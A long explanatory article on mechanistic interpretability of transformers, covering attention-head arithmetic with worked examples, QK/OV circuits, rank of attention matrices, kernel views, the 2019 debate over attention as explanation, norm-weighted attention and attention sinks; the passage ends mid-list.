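# Attention maps, low-rank structure and fixed-kernel clustering as evidence of how transformers work

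## What attention computes and why these three kinds of evidence are used

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens (words, word fragments or other units) through a stack of layers. Today's large language models are transformers, and biologists train the same design on proteins and gene activity. A transformer's central operation is attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights until its predictions are good, but nobody writes down what the finished weights compute. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the trained model.

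Much of that work relies on three kinds of evidence. An attention map is a table of weights showing how much each position draws on every other. A low-rank summary replaces a large matrix with a few directions that account for most of it. A clustering sorts the model's internal vectors into groups using a fixed similarity measure. Each describes numbers inside the model, and none alone establishes why the model gave a particular output. The arithmetic of a single attention head shows what each one measures and what it leaves out.

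### One attention head, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for every position. The vector starts as a representation of the token, and every layer reads from it and adds its result back. An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. The layer is usually described as stacking the heads' results and multiplying them by one large output matrix. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results, so researchers can write down the contribution of a single head.

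For each position i, a head of dimension d does the following.

1. It multiplies the residual vector xᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, a key kᵢ = W_K xᵢ and a value vᵢ = W_V xᵢ.
2. It takes the dot product of the query at i with the key at each position j and divides by √d. The result is a score.
3. In a model that predicts the next token, a causal mask removes every position after i.
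4. Softmax exponentiates the remaining scores and divides them by their total, so that they become positive weights that sum to 1.
5. The head averages the values with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix W_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at i.

In symbols, with sums running over positions up to i:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

outputᵢ = W_O Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

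The table of all the aᵢⱼ is the attention map.

Heads in real models typically have 64 or 128 dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show the arithmetic. Each query, key and value is then a single number, and √d is 1. The example here has three tokens with residual vectors of width two, and its weights are W_Q = (0.5, 1), W_K = (1, −1) and W_V = (1, 3).

| Position | Residual vector | Query | Key | Value |
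|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0 | 4 |

At position 3 the scores are 1.5, −1.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 4.48, 0.22 and 1, which sum to 5.70, so the attention weights are 0.786, 0.039 and 0.175. The weighted average of the values is 0.786 × 1 + 0.039 × 3 + 0.175 × 4, or 1.60. If W_O turns a number z into the vector (0.5z, −0.5z), the head adds (0.80, −0.80), and the residual vector at position 3 goes from (1, 1) to (1.80, 0.20). The same steps at position 2 give weights of 0.881 and 0.119, and position 1 can attend only to itself.

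| | Weight on 1 | Weight on 2 | Weight on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Position 2 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0 |
| Position 3 | 0.786 | 0.039 | 0.175 |

The last row gives position 1 by far the largest weight, but position 3 contributes almost as much because its value is four times as large. Of the total of 1.60, position 1 supplies 0.79 and position 3 supplies 0.70. The map leaves out the values, so even in a head this small, a weight does not measure contribution.

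### The QK and OV circuits

Queries, keys and values are intermediate steps that can be substituted out of the formula. The score between positions i and j becomes xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ / √d, and the output becomes a sum of terms aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ. Two matrix products therefore describe the whole head. Elhage and colleagues write them as W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which determines where the head attends, and W_OV = W_O W_V, which determines what it outputs from the positions it attends to. Researchers call these two computations the QK circuit and the OV circuit.

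The split lets researchers isolate the OV side. They can run a model once, store its attention maps, and run it again with those maps held fixed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore layer normalisation (a rescaling step), the output of the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and any change in it comes through the OV side.

Because a head uses separate matrices to determine where it attends and what it outputs, it cannot represent every three-way combination of tokens, and this leads to predictable errors. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". The same head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", and they often found such errors in their one-layer models. A single attention map would not reveal these errors, because they come from how the two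 matrices combine.

These results come from models with at most two layers and without the feed-forward blocks (MLPs) that alternate with attention in ordinary transformers. The activation function in those blocks means they can't be analyzed linearly in the same way. Depth also complicates the analysis, because from the second layer on, queries and keys depend on the outputs of heads in earlier layers. Mechanisms such as induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, rely on this dependence.

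### Three matrices, three ranks

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. A rank-one matrix is one column multiplied by one row, and a matrix of rank r is a sum of r such products. "Low-rank" attention in a paper may refer to the QK weights, the scores before softmax, or the map after softmax.

| Matrix | Size | Limit on its rank | Rank in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
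| QK weights, W_QK | residual width × residual width | head dimension | 1 |
| Scores, QKᵀ / √d | tokens × tokens | head dimension | 1 |
| Attention map | tokens × tokens | number of tokens | 3 |

The limit on the QK weights is a design decision. In the standard models that Elhage and colleagues studied, twelve heads of dimension 64 share a residual stream of width 768, so W_QK has 768 rows and columns but a rank of at most 64. This reduces the computation attention needs, but *Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (2025) points out that a standard head cannot represent the plain dot product of two residual vectors, a natural measure of similarity, because that requires a full-rank matrix. The score matrix also has rank at most d, even for a text of ten thousand tokens, because the matrices Q and K, which stack the queries and keys of all tokens,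 have only d columns each.

Softmax removes the limit because it exponentiates each score separately. *Bidirectional Generative Pre-training for Improving Healthcare Time-series Representation Learning* (2024) and *Kronecker Mask and Interpretive Prompts are Language-Action Video Learners* (2025) both use a short proof for attention with a causal mask. The mask makes every entry above the diagonal zero, and softmax makes every diagonal entry positive. The map's determinant is therefore the product of its diagonal entries, which cannot be zero, so the map has full rank for any weights and any text. In the example, the determinant is 1 × 0.119 × 0.175, or about 0.02.

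Without a mask, the attention map usually has full rank, but this is not guaranteed. *RankFormer* (2026) gives a construction in which each token has a different number uᵢ and the scores are proportional to uᵢuⱼ. The score matrix has rank one, but the map has rank n. *Contrastive Attention Mitigates Spectral Bias in Spiking Transformers* (2026) explains this increase in rank with the series exp(S) = 1 + S + S∘S/2 + …, where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication and 1 is a matrix of ones. Each such product can have a higher rank than its factors. The inequality that paper cites, rank(A∘B) ≤ rank(A) × rank(B), gives only an upper bound, so it does not prove that the rank rises. The paper's conclusion that the map has full rank "almost everywhere" is still correct, because the determinant of exp(S) is an analytic function of the queries and keys, and one non-zero case such as *RankFormer*'s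 confines the exceptions to a set of measure zero. *Paying Attention to Facts* (2025) gives another way for low-rank scores to produce a full-rank map. If each diagonal score is the largest in its row, multiplying all scores by a large enough constant keeps their rank the same but brings the map close to the identity matrix, which has full rank.

A small head dimension limits which attention maps a head can produce, but the rank of a map does not show this limit. *Low-Rank Bottleneck in Multi-head Attention Models* (Bhojanapalli, Yun and colleagues, 2020) proves that when the head dimension is below the number of tokens, there are inputs and attention maps for which no query and key weights produce the map from the inputs. Its counterexample has two tokens with residual values 1 and 0. The second token's query is zero whatever the query weights are, so both its scores are zero and it must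 attend equally to the two tokens. It cannot, for example, attend 0.75 to one and 0.25 to the other. The map still has rank two as long as the first token's attention is uneven.

The theorem concerns exact reproduction of an arbitrary map. Approximate reproduction requires much less. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021) shows that a head dimension growing with the logarithm of the sequence length is enough for the maps its theorem covers, including causal ones. Bhojanapalli and colleagues also report only a small loss in practice. With the parameter count fixed, BERT-large, a 24-layer language model, scored 90.89 on a question-answering benchmark with 8 heads and 90.45 with 32 narrower ones.

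### SVD, principal components and k-means

Exact rank counts every direction in a matrix, however faint. Most empirical claims concern effective rank, the number of directions needed to account for, say, 90% of the matrix's variance. Analysts measure it with singular value decomposition (SVD), which decomposes any matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, ordered from the largest singular value σ to the smallest. The sum of the first r pieces is the rank-r matrix closest to the original in squared error. Each piece's share of the variance is its σ² divided by the sum of all the σ²'s.

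Principal component analysis (PCA) applies the same idea to a collection of vectors. It subtracts their mean and finds the directions along which they vary most. An analyst can then plot thousands of vectors on two axes or describe each with a few coordinates.

K-means sorts vectors into k groups, where the analyst picks k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It always returns k groups, even if the data contain no real groups. The result also depends on the coordinates. If the head in the example above had a second dimension, multiplying one coordinate of every key by ten and dividing the same coordinate of every query by ten would not change its scores. But it would change the distances between keys, and so might change the clusters.

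The two limits on rank in the table above are the same for weights and scores, but their effective ranks differ greatly. In the single-author preprint *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, Lee (2026) measured both in five language models from GPT-2 to Mistral-7B, using 256-token passages from five books. Lee subtracted each row's mean from the scores, which leaves the attention map unchanged. In the median head, capturing 90% of the variance took 38 to 75 components for the QK weights, depending on the model, and 2 to 11 for the scores. In GPT-2, it took 49 of 64 components for the weights and 2 for the scores.

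Lee concludes that the compressibility comes from the language, not the weights. The comparison shows that a head's own QK weights are not the source, but it doesn't rule out the rest of the model, because earlier layers' weights help produce the vectors that reach a head in a middle layer. A related measurement on keys fits his further claim that the important directions change with the text. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (Serret, Cortinovis and colleagues, 2026) describes Loki, a method for speeding up attention, whose designers applied PCA to the keys of several models over a large body of text. Reaching 90% of the variance took about 80 of 128 components on average. Keys are different from scores, but a few directions that suffice for one passage may well not suffice for many.

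After softmax, the map can have full rank and still be close to a low-rank matrix. *SMYRF* (2020) found that the singular values of maps in pretrained BERT and in BigGAN, an image generator, fell exponentially in most heads. Serret and colleagues plotted the singular values for Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, on one input, a research paper's abstract. These fell steeply for the exponentiated scores and less steeply after each row was divided by its sum.

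A low-rank summary of an attention map can capture nearly all the variance and still change the weights or the output considerably. The three-token map above has rank three, and its first component carries 98.7% of the variance. Keeping only that component lowers the weighted sum at position 3 from 1.60 to 1.11, or to 1.26 if the row is rescaled to sum to 1. The discarded 1.3% held most of position 3's weight on itself, which in this example multiplies the largest value. Lee found a similar effect on a larger scale. Keeping 20 components of the scores preserved 96 to 99% of the variance, but in the worst row of a typical head, between a quarter and two fifths of the attention weight moved to other positions. He lists the effects on the head's output, later layers and the model's predictions as open questions.

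### Attention as a kernel smoother, and two meanings of "fixed kernel"

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two things are. Statisticians have long used kernel smoothers, which estimate a quantity at one point by averaging its known values at other points, with more weight on the more similar ones. Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, observe that attention has this form:

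outputᵢ = Σⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) v(xⱼ) / Σⱼ κ(xᵢ, xⱼ), with κ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d)

The sums run over the positions that the mask leaves visible, and v(xⱼ) is the value. The output matrix W_O then acts as before.

The rewriting is exact, but "kernel" has a looser meaning here than in mathematics. A strict kernel is symmetric and positive semidefinite, and Tsai and colleagues note that the one in attention need not be either. In the example, κ is not symmetric, since it is 4.48 from position 3 to position 1 and 1 from position 1 to position 3. Theorems about strict kernels therefore do not apply to attention without further argument. Tsai and colleagues also trained transformers with symmetric kernels and got similar performance on translation and text prediction. This is evidence about what can be trained, but it does not establish what the heads of an existing model compute.

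"Fixed kernel" can refer to two practices. An analyst may group the model's internal vectors using a similarity measure chosen in advance, such as Euclidean distance or the cosine of the angle between two vectors. A theorist may instead define an idealised transformer in which every layer has the same weights, so that the same kernel is applied repeatedly, and then prove what happens to the tokens. In a trained model, the exponential is the same everywhere, but W_Q and W_K differ between heads and between layers.

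The similarity measure an analyst chooses can differ greatly from the one the head computes. In the example, the residual vectors at positions 1 and 2, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at the same distance and the same angle from (1, 1) at position 3, so they are equally similar to it by either standard measure. But the head gives position 1 twenty times the weight of position 2.

### What makes this evidence attractive

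Attention maps are easy to obtain because the model computes them on every run, and a researcher only has to save them. They are also easy to read, since each row and column corresponds to a word and the weights in each row sum to 1. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, attribute the early enthusiasm for attention maps to this readability. They contrast earlier recurrent networks, which offered only opaque internal states, with attention, which gave explicit token-to-token maps that resembled the way people read.

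Low-rank structure is appealing as evidence partly because the architecture guarantees that each head works through a small number of dimensions, and a person can inspect a handful of directions and try to name them. But finding that W_QK has rank 64 only recovers the head dimension. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (Lee, 2026) separates facts that hold for any weights and any input, such as the limit on the rank of the scores, from regularities that appear in trained models without being required. Its main example of a regularity is that the lengths of key vectors stay fairly even across positions. On a measure where 1 means perfectly even, 16 trained models averaged 1.5, but the paper reports that randomly initialised models also score about 1.5. A pattern that every trained model shares may therefore not come from training, and comparing trained models with randomly initialised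 ones is the way to find out.

If a model's internal vectors fall into a few tight groups, the model may be sorting its inputs into categories and handling each by its own rule, as a hand-written program would. Engineers also use clustering to reduce computation. Several of the methods that Serret and colleagues review apply k-means to keys, or to keys and queries, so that the model can compute exact attention only within the most relevant groups. For that purpose, the clusters only need to preserve the output well enough while reducing computation. A claim about mechanism requires more, namely that the model itself treats the members of a group alike.

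### Causal claims and how researchers test them

A causal claim is about how the output would change if someone changed a specific part of the model. Kadem and Zheng distinguish an explanation's plausibility (whether it makes sense to people) from its faithfulness (whether it matches what the model computes). An attention map in which a verb attends to its subject is plausible to anyone who knows grammar, but whether it is faithful depends on how the output changes when someone changes the attention.

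The simplest intervention is ablation, in which the researcher removes or neutralises a component and measures the change in the model's output. Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero; in the example, the vector at position 3 would stay at (1, 1). Mean ablation substitutes the head's average output over a dataset, which keeps the model closer to its normal operating conditions. Resample ablation substitutes the head's output on a different input.

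Activation patching is a more specific method. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines it as storing internal values from one run, using them to overwrite the corresponding values in a run on a different input, and observing the effect. It is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes reserving "activation patch" for swaps between runs, but others also use the term for ablations.

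The direction of the swap determines what it is evidence for. Suppose one prompt leads the model to the right answer and an altered prompt does not. If copying a component's value from the good run into the bad one recovers the answer, that is evidence that the component is sufficient in that setting. Losing the answer when the value is copied the other way is evidence that the component is necessary. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) draws the same distinction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and the way the prompt is altered could also change which components appear important.

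These tools can be used to distinguish four statements that discussions of attention often conflate. For example, a model given "The pilots near the gate" might predict "are" rather than "is".

- A pattern is present. At the last position, some head places most of its weight on "pilots". The attention map is enough to establish this.
- Information is present. The residual vector at the last position differs between plural and singular subjects, so that a separate classifier, trained by the analyst, can tell them apart. The model itself may make no use of the difference.
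- The model uses the information. If the researcher replaces the part of that vector which carries number with the corresponding part from "The pilot near the gate", the prediction moves from "are" to "is".
- The model uses it in this way. The plural travels from "pilots" to the last position through this head, because the head attends to the noun and copies its number.

Testing the last statement requires narrower experiments than testing the third. One is to hold the head's attention map fixed and swap only the value it reads at "pilots", then hold the values fixed and swap only the map. Another is to block the head and check whether the model still makes the same prediction. If it does, the model may still be using the subject's number but getting it by another route.

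## Attention weights as explanations, from text classifiers to attention sinks

In 2019 several groups tested whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Most of their models were text classifiers built on recurrent networks, not transformers. In a typical classifier, a bidirectional LSTM reads the text word by word in both directions and produces a vector for each word, called its hidden state. A single attention layer gives each hidden state a weight, averages the states with those weights and passes the average to a classification layer. This design produces only one attention map per text, and analysts often highlighted the words with the largest weights as the reasons for a decision.

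### Changing the weights of a trained classifier

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a model's prediction, they should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They checked both on film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and several other kinds of text.

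For the first check, they used two measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how sensitive the prediction is to a small change in the word, here with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out measures how far the prediction moves when the word is deleted. They ranked words by attention weight and by each measure, then compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. On IMDb film reviews, τ averaged 0.37 between attention weights and gradients and about 0.30 between attention weights and leave-one-out scores. In classifying posts as hockey or baseball, it was about 0.1 for both. The two importance measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

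When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the IMDb figure for gradients rose to about 0.65. They therefore suspected that the LSTM had lowered the figure. Each of its hidden states can carry information from the whole text, so a large weight on the state at "waste" is not necessarily a large weight on the word "waste".

The same mixing can make the weights interchangeable. If every hidden state were the same vector h, any weights that sum to 1 would give h as the average, so the prediction would not depend on the weights. For their second check, Jain and Wallace kept a trained model's hidden states and changed only the weights. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and took the median change in the prediction. They also searched, for each text, for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing a classifier's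 prediction by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the model attended mainly to "waste". They found weights that fell mainly on "was" and gave the same prediction, a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Shuffling that review's weights changed the prediction by a median of 0.006.

They found many such cases in every dataset. The clearest exception was patients the model classed as diabetic. A few words in a discharge summary are strong evidence of diabetes, and moving attention away from those words did change the prediction.

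In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) asked only whether the weights identify important inputs to the attention layer itself, a weaker requirement than identifying important words in the original text. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed.

One of Serrano and Smith's models sorted questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics, with a final attention layer over sentences. Erasing the sentence with the highest weight changed the predicted topic in 9.2% of cases, compared with 1.8% for a randomly chosen sentence. A high weight is therefore some evidence of importance, but in about nine cases out of ten, erasing the highest-weighted sentence left the prediction unchanged. Serrano and Smith point out that several sentences in a question may each be enough to reveal its topic.

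To allow for such redundancy, they erased inputs cumulatively until the decision changed. If attention ranked the inputs well, erasing them in order of weight should change the decision quickly, but erasing them in order of gradient usually changed it sooner. In every model with an encoder, texts where gradients needed fewer erasures outnumbered texts where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In models without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that the cause is the mixing of words before the attention layer.

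### Weights that a model can learn

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the network that computes them. No trained model had produced the substituted weights. The search for them also ran separately for each text, which gave it a lot of freedom. For an IMDb review of average length, it could adjust 179 weights, one per token, while keeping a single output number fixed. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests they considered fairer and ran them on LSTM classifiers.

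They first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by training versions that gave every word the same weight. On two news datasets, the F1 score (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) barely changed, falling from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. They set both datasets aside because, in their words, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of the two was the hockey and baseball task, where Jain and Wallace had found the weakest correlations.

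Next they trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points, to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. On short film-review sentences (the SST dataset), the maps barely changed. On the discharge summaries of patients without diabetes, they changed a lot, so very different adversarial weights are less surprising there. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) also found unstable attention across random seeds and singled out the diabetes data. A map from one training run therefore describes that run rather than the task, though it isn't necessarily false, since each copy may compute its answer in its own way.

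The third test imposed the LSTM's weights on a simpler network that processes each word without seeing its neighbours. The fourth trained a new LSTM, the adversary, to give the same predictions as the original with different attention. Its training loss for each text was

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for predictions, α for attention weights, and the subscripts a and b for the adversary and the original (base) model. TVD measures the distance between the two predictions, KL measures how much the two sets of weights differ, and λ sets how strongly training rewards that difference. The adversary has one set of parameters for all texts, so it cannot choose weights freely for each. Wiegreffe and Pinter then imposed the adversary's weights on the simple network too.

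| F1 score | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, original LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's attention weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, so they carry information about which words matter for the task. This does not show how the LSTM used those words, because a second model can benefit from information that the first model does not use.

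The adversary's weights were much worse guides on three of the four datasets, which Wiegreffe and Pinter took as evidence that ordinary attention learns something an adversary cannot easily fake. The IMDb result also supports the other side, because it shows that an LSTM can classify reviews as well as before while its attention map highlights unhelpful words. The IMDb adversary scored 0.905, as high as the original, although its weights differed from the original's by 0.615 on a scale where 0.69 means no overlap, and were less useful to the simple network than equal weights. On the diabetes data, an adversary whose attention differed about as much scored only 0.690, against the original's 0.775.

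Such adversaries seem easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) applied the same training method to question answering and to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but the method failed to produce different attention on these tasks. This failure may reflect a limit of the method, but it is a reason not to extend the classification results to every use of attention.

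Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, considered a developer who wants to hide what a model relies on. They chose words the model was supposed to ignore and added the penalty −λ log(1 − m) to its training loss, where m is the total attention on those words. In one task, models had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data that the researchers had skewed so that gender helped predict the answer. BERT, a transformer, had an accuracy of 97.2% with the gender words present and 95.0% without them. When the researchers penalised whichever head attended most to those words, the most attention any head gave them fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, but accuracy was still 97.1%. That is well above 95.0%, so the model was evidently still using gender.

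They showed three graduate students the resulting maps, which came from LSTM versions of the classifier that were all about 96% accurate. With the ordinary map, the students judged that gender had influenced 66% of predictions. With the manipulated map, they judged that it had influenced none, and they rated that map almost as trustworthy as the ordinary one (2.67 versus 3.00 out of 4). A map from an adversary like Wiegreffe and Pinter's scored only 1.00, because it tended to put all its weight on a single uninformative word.

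The manipulation sometimes failed. On film reviews padded with an irrelevant sentence, shifting the LSTM's attention away from the review lowered its accuracy from 77% to about 61%. The same shift did not lower BERT's accuracy.

Pruthi and colleagues also traced how the models stayed accurate despite the penalty, using a task where pronouns alone determined the answer. After training the LSTM, they set its remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, and it still classified over 99% of texts correctly because neighbouring hidden states already held the information. The same change reduced the accuracy of a model with no encoder to about 50%, because no other word's vector held that information. This model had used the pronouns through very small attention weights, and training had made the pronouns' vectors much longer to compensate.

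### What the two sides meant by "explanation"

Jain and Wallace wanted an explanation to be faithful, meaning that it identifies the words responsible for the prediction, and also exclusive. If one attention map highlights "waste", another highlights "was" and both lead to the same output, they saw no grounds for calling either one the reason. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an attention map can be one explanation among several, and that a plausible account is enough for some purposes. They thought it made sense to require exclusivity only for someone who wants to understand how the model as a whole links inputs to outputs.

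Kadem and Zheng write that the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations resolved the dispute. The distinction clarified the terms, but it did not make attention maps faithful explanations. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves wrote that their adversarial models should make anyone seeking a single faithful reading hesitate.

The two sides agreed on much of the evidence. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with gradients and leave-one-out scores convincing. They also confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some LSTM classifiers, though they thought the text-by-text search had made such weights seem easier to find than they are. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, that many irrelevant words in a text could lower Kendall's τ, and that a trained attention layer might be very unlikely to produce the weights they had substituted.

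The remaining dispute was whether weights that no model had produced are evidence about a model. They are evidence about the layer after attention. Substituting them is an intervention, and it shows that this layer gives nearly the same answer for many different weightings of the same hidden states. The prediction for that review therefore did not depend on the weight on "waste". The model may still have learned to attend to informative words, and the test with the simple network supports this. Non-uniqueness also occurs outside LSTMs. Theorists have proved that transformers with very different attention maps can solve the same bracket-matching task.

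*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the debate was based largely on encoder models doing classification. A language model that generates text has hundreds of heads and no single attention map to read. However, we can still work out what one large weight means in any head from that head's arithmetic.

### Weight times value

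An attention map omits the values, as the earlier three-token example showed. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) write each term of a head's output as αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), where f(xⱼ) is the value vector multiplied by the output matrix. They proposed measuring the length of each term, which is the weight αᵢⱼ times the length of f(xⱼ).

Suppose a head attends to three tokens, and the separator's transformed value is almost zero.

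| Token | Weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weight × length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 0.8 | (0.05, 0) | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Noun | 0.1 | (3, 4) | 5 | 0.50 |
| Verb | 0.1 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.10 |

The head's output is (0.34, 0.50). The noun has an eighth of the separator's weight but contributes more than twelve times as much to the output. Setting the separator's value to zero changes the output only to (0.30, 0.50).

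By contrast, if the head cannot attend to the separator, the remaining weights must still sum to 1, so the noun and the verb get 0.5 each and the output becomes (1.5, 2.5), nearly five times as long as before. The separator contributes almost nothing itself, but the weight it absorbs keeps the other contributions small. Whether this token matters therefore depends on whether the question is about its content or its share of the attention.

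The same arithmetic partly explains why gradients outperformed weights for Serrano and Smith. If the attention layer's output is c = Σⱼ αⱼhⱼ, the derivative of a prediction y with respect to one weight αⱼ is the dot product of ∂y/∂c with the hidden state hⱼ. This derivative depends on the length of hⱼ and on whether hⱼ points in a direction that affects the prediction, neither of which is included in the weight alone.

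Kobayashi and colleagues applied their measure to all 144 heads of BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Clark and colleagues had found in 2019 that many of these heads put very large weights on the separator token that marks the end of a paragraph, and that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They had suggested that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add. Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements fit this explanation. The more attention a separator received, the shorter its transformed value tended to be (rank correlation −0.69), so separators contributed little to the heads' outputs despite their large weights. For ordinary tokens, the correlation was −0.06.

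Common words followed a similar pattern. The rarer a word was, the longer its transformed value tended to be (a correlation of 0.75), while its average attention weight had almost no relation to its frequency (0.06). Frequent words therefore contribute little in BERT because their transformed values are short, which an attention map would not show. *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory* (2021) found a comparable mismatch in GPT-2, where tokens that receive little attention can have much longer values than tokens that receive a lot.

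Multiplying attention weights by vector length describes a head's output better, but it still leaves out direction. Two long contributions that point in opposite directions can cancel, and later layers may not use the head's output. A norm-weighted map therefore needs to be tested with the same interventions as an ordinary attention map before it can support a claim about the model's prediction.

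### Attention sinks

BERT's separators are an early example of what researchers now call an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In language models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues introduced the name in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which aimed to let such models process very long texts efficiently. A model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and the obvious way to save memory is to keep only the most recent ones.

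This worked until the first tokens dropped out of storage. They measured the damage with perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. For Llama-2-13B reading a book of 65,000 tokens, perplexity was 5,158 with only the latest 1,024 tokens in storage, but 5.40 with the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. It was 5.60 when they replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, so the model needed something in those positions, but not the original words. The effect varied between models. Without the first tokens, perplexity rose from 12.12 to 17.90 for Falcon-7B and from 14.99 to 460 for MPT-7B.

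Attention maps of Llama-2-7B showed heavy weight on the first token in nearly every layer after the second. Xiao and colleagues attributed this to softmax, which forces each head to distribute a total weight of 1 even if no earlier token is relevant. Every later position can attend to the first token, so heads easily learn to put the surplus weight there. Deleting the first token removes most of the softmax denominator and inflates all the other weights, as deleting the separator did in the example.

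Moving large attention weights around in 2019 had often changed nothing, but removing a few meaningless tokens here ruined the model. Testing a token's content separately from its share of attention shows how the two results are compatible. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) did this in a small controlled task in which a head should sometimes leave its input unchanged. The head put 99.3% of its attention on the first token at positions where it should leave its input unchanged, compared with 1.2% at other positions. Setting that token's value to zero barely changed the error, from 0.01869 to 0.01867. Blocking attention to the token and rescaling the other weights made performance substantially worse. Giving the sink token an ordinary value also disrupted the positions that relied on it, which confirms that its value has to be close to zero for the sink to work.

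*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) described sinks in trained language models similarly. It found them across autoregressive models, even small ones, and concluded that they act like a bias on the keys that stores extra attention and may add nothing to the values. The sinks appeared only after effective training on enough data.

### Why sinks form and what removing them does

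Softmax makes attention weights sum to 1, so surplus attention has to go somewhere, and experiments that change the attention formula support this explanation of sinks. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which weights need not sum to 1, and found no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) kept softmax but multiplied each head's output by a gate that depends on the current token and is often close to zero. Models trained this way on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sink and performed better than ungated ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that a head that can output nothing does not need a token to attend to when idle.

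Providing a substitute sink works less reliably. Xiao and colleagues trained small models with an extra learned token at the start of every text, and keeping that one token was enough for stable performance. They also tried adding 1 to the softmax denominator, which is equivalent to attending to an invisible token with a value of zero, but that model still depended on its real first tokens. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink in a large language model. Some heads used it, others still attended to the first token, and the developers left it out of the final design.

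*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that sinks help a trained model by preventing over-mixing, in which repeated attention makes the vectors at different positions nearly indistinguishable. This can happen in a deep model with a long context. A head that attends to the sink mixes in almost nothing, which slows the process. The paper illustrates this by altering one early token and tracking how the change spreads through the model with and without a sink.

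Other accounts give the sink a more active role. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025) cites a geometric account, in which sinks provide stable reference points for the model's internal coordinates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports another, in which the model stores information at the sink and retrieves it later. If this is true of some heads, their sink's value is not negligible, and an analyst cannot conclude that a head attending to the first token is idle without measuring what it reads there.

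*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes the steps by which a sink forms in a common transformer design.

1. A few early feed-forward blocks produce extremely large numbers in the residual stream at certain tokens.
2. The residual stream carries these numbers through the middle layers.
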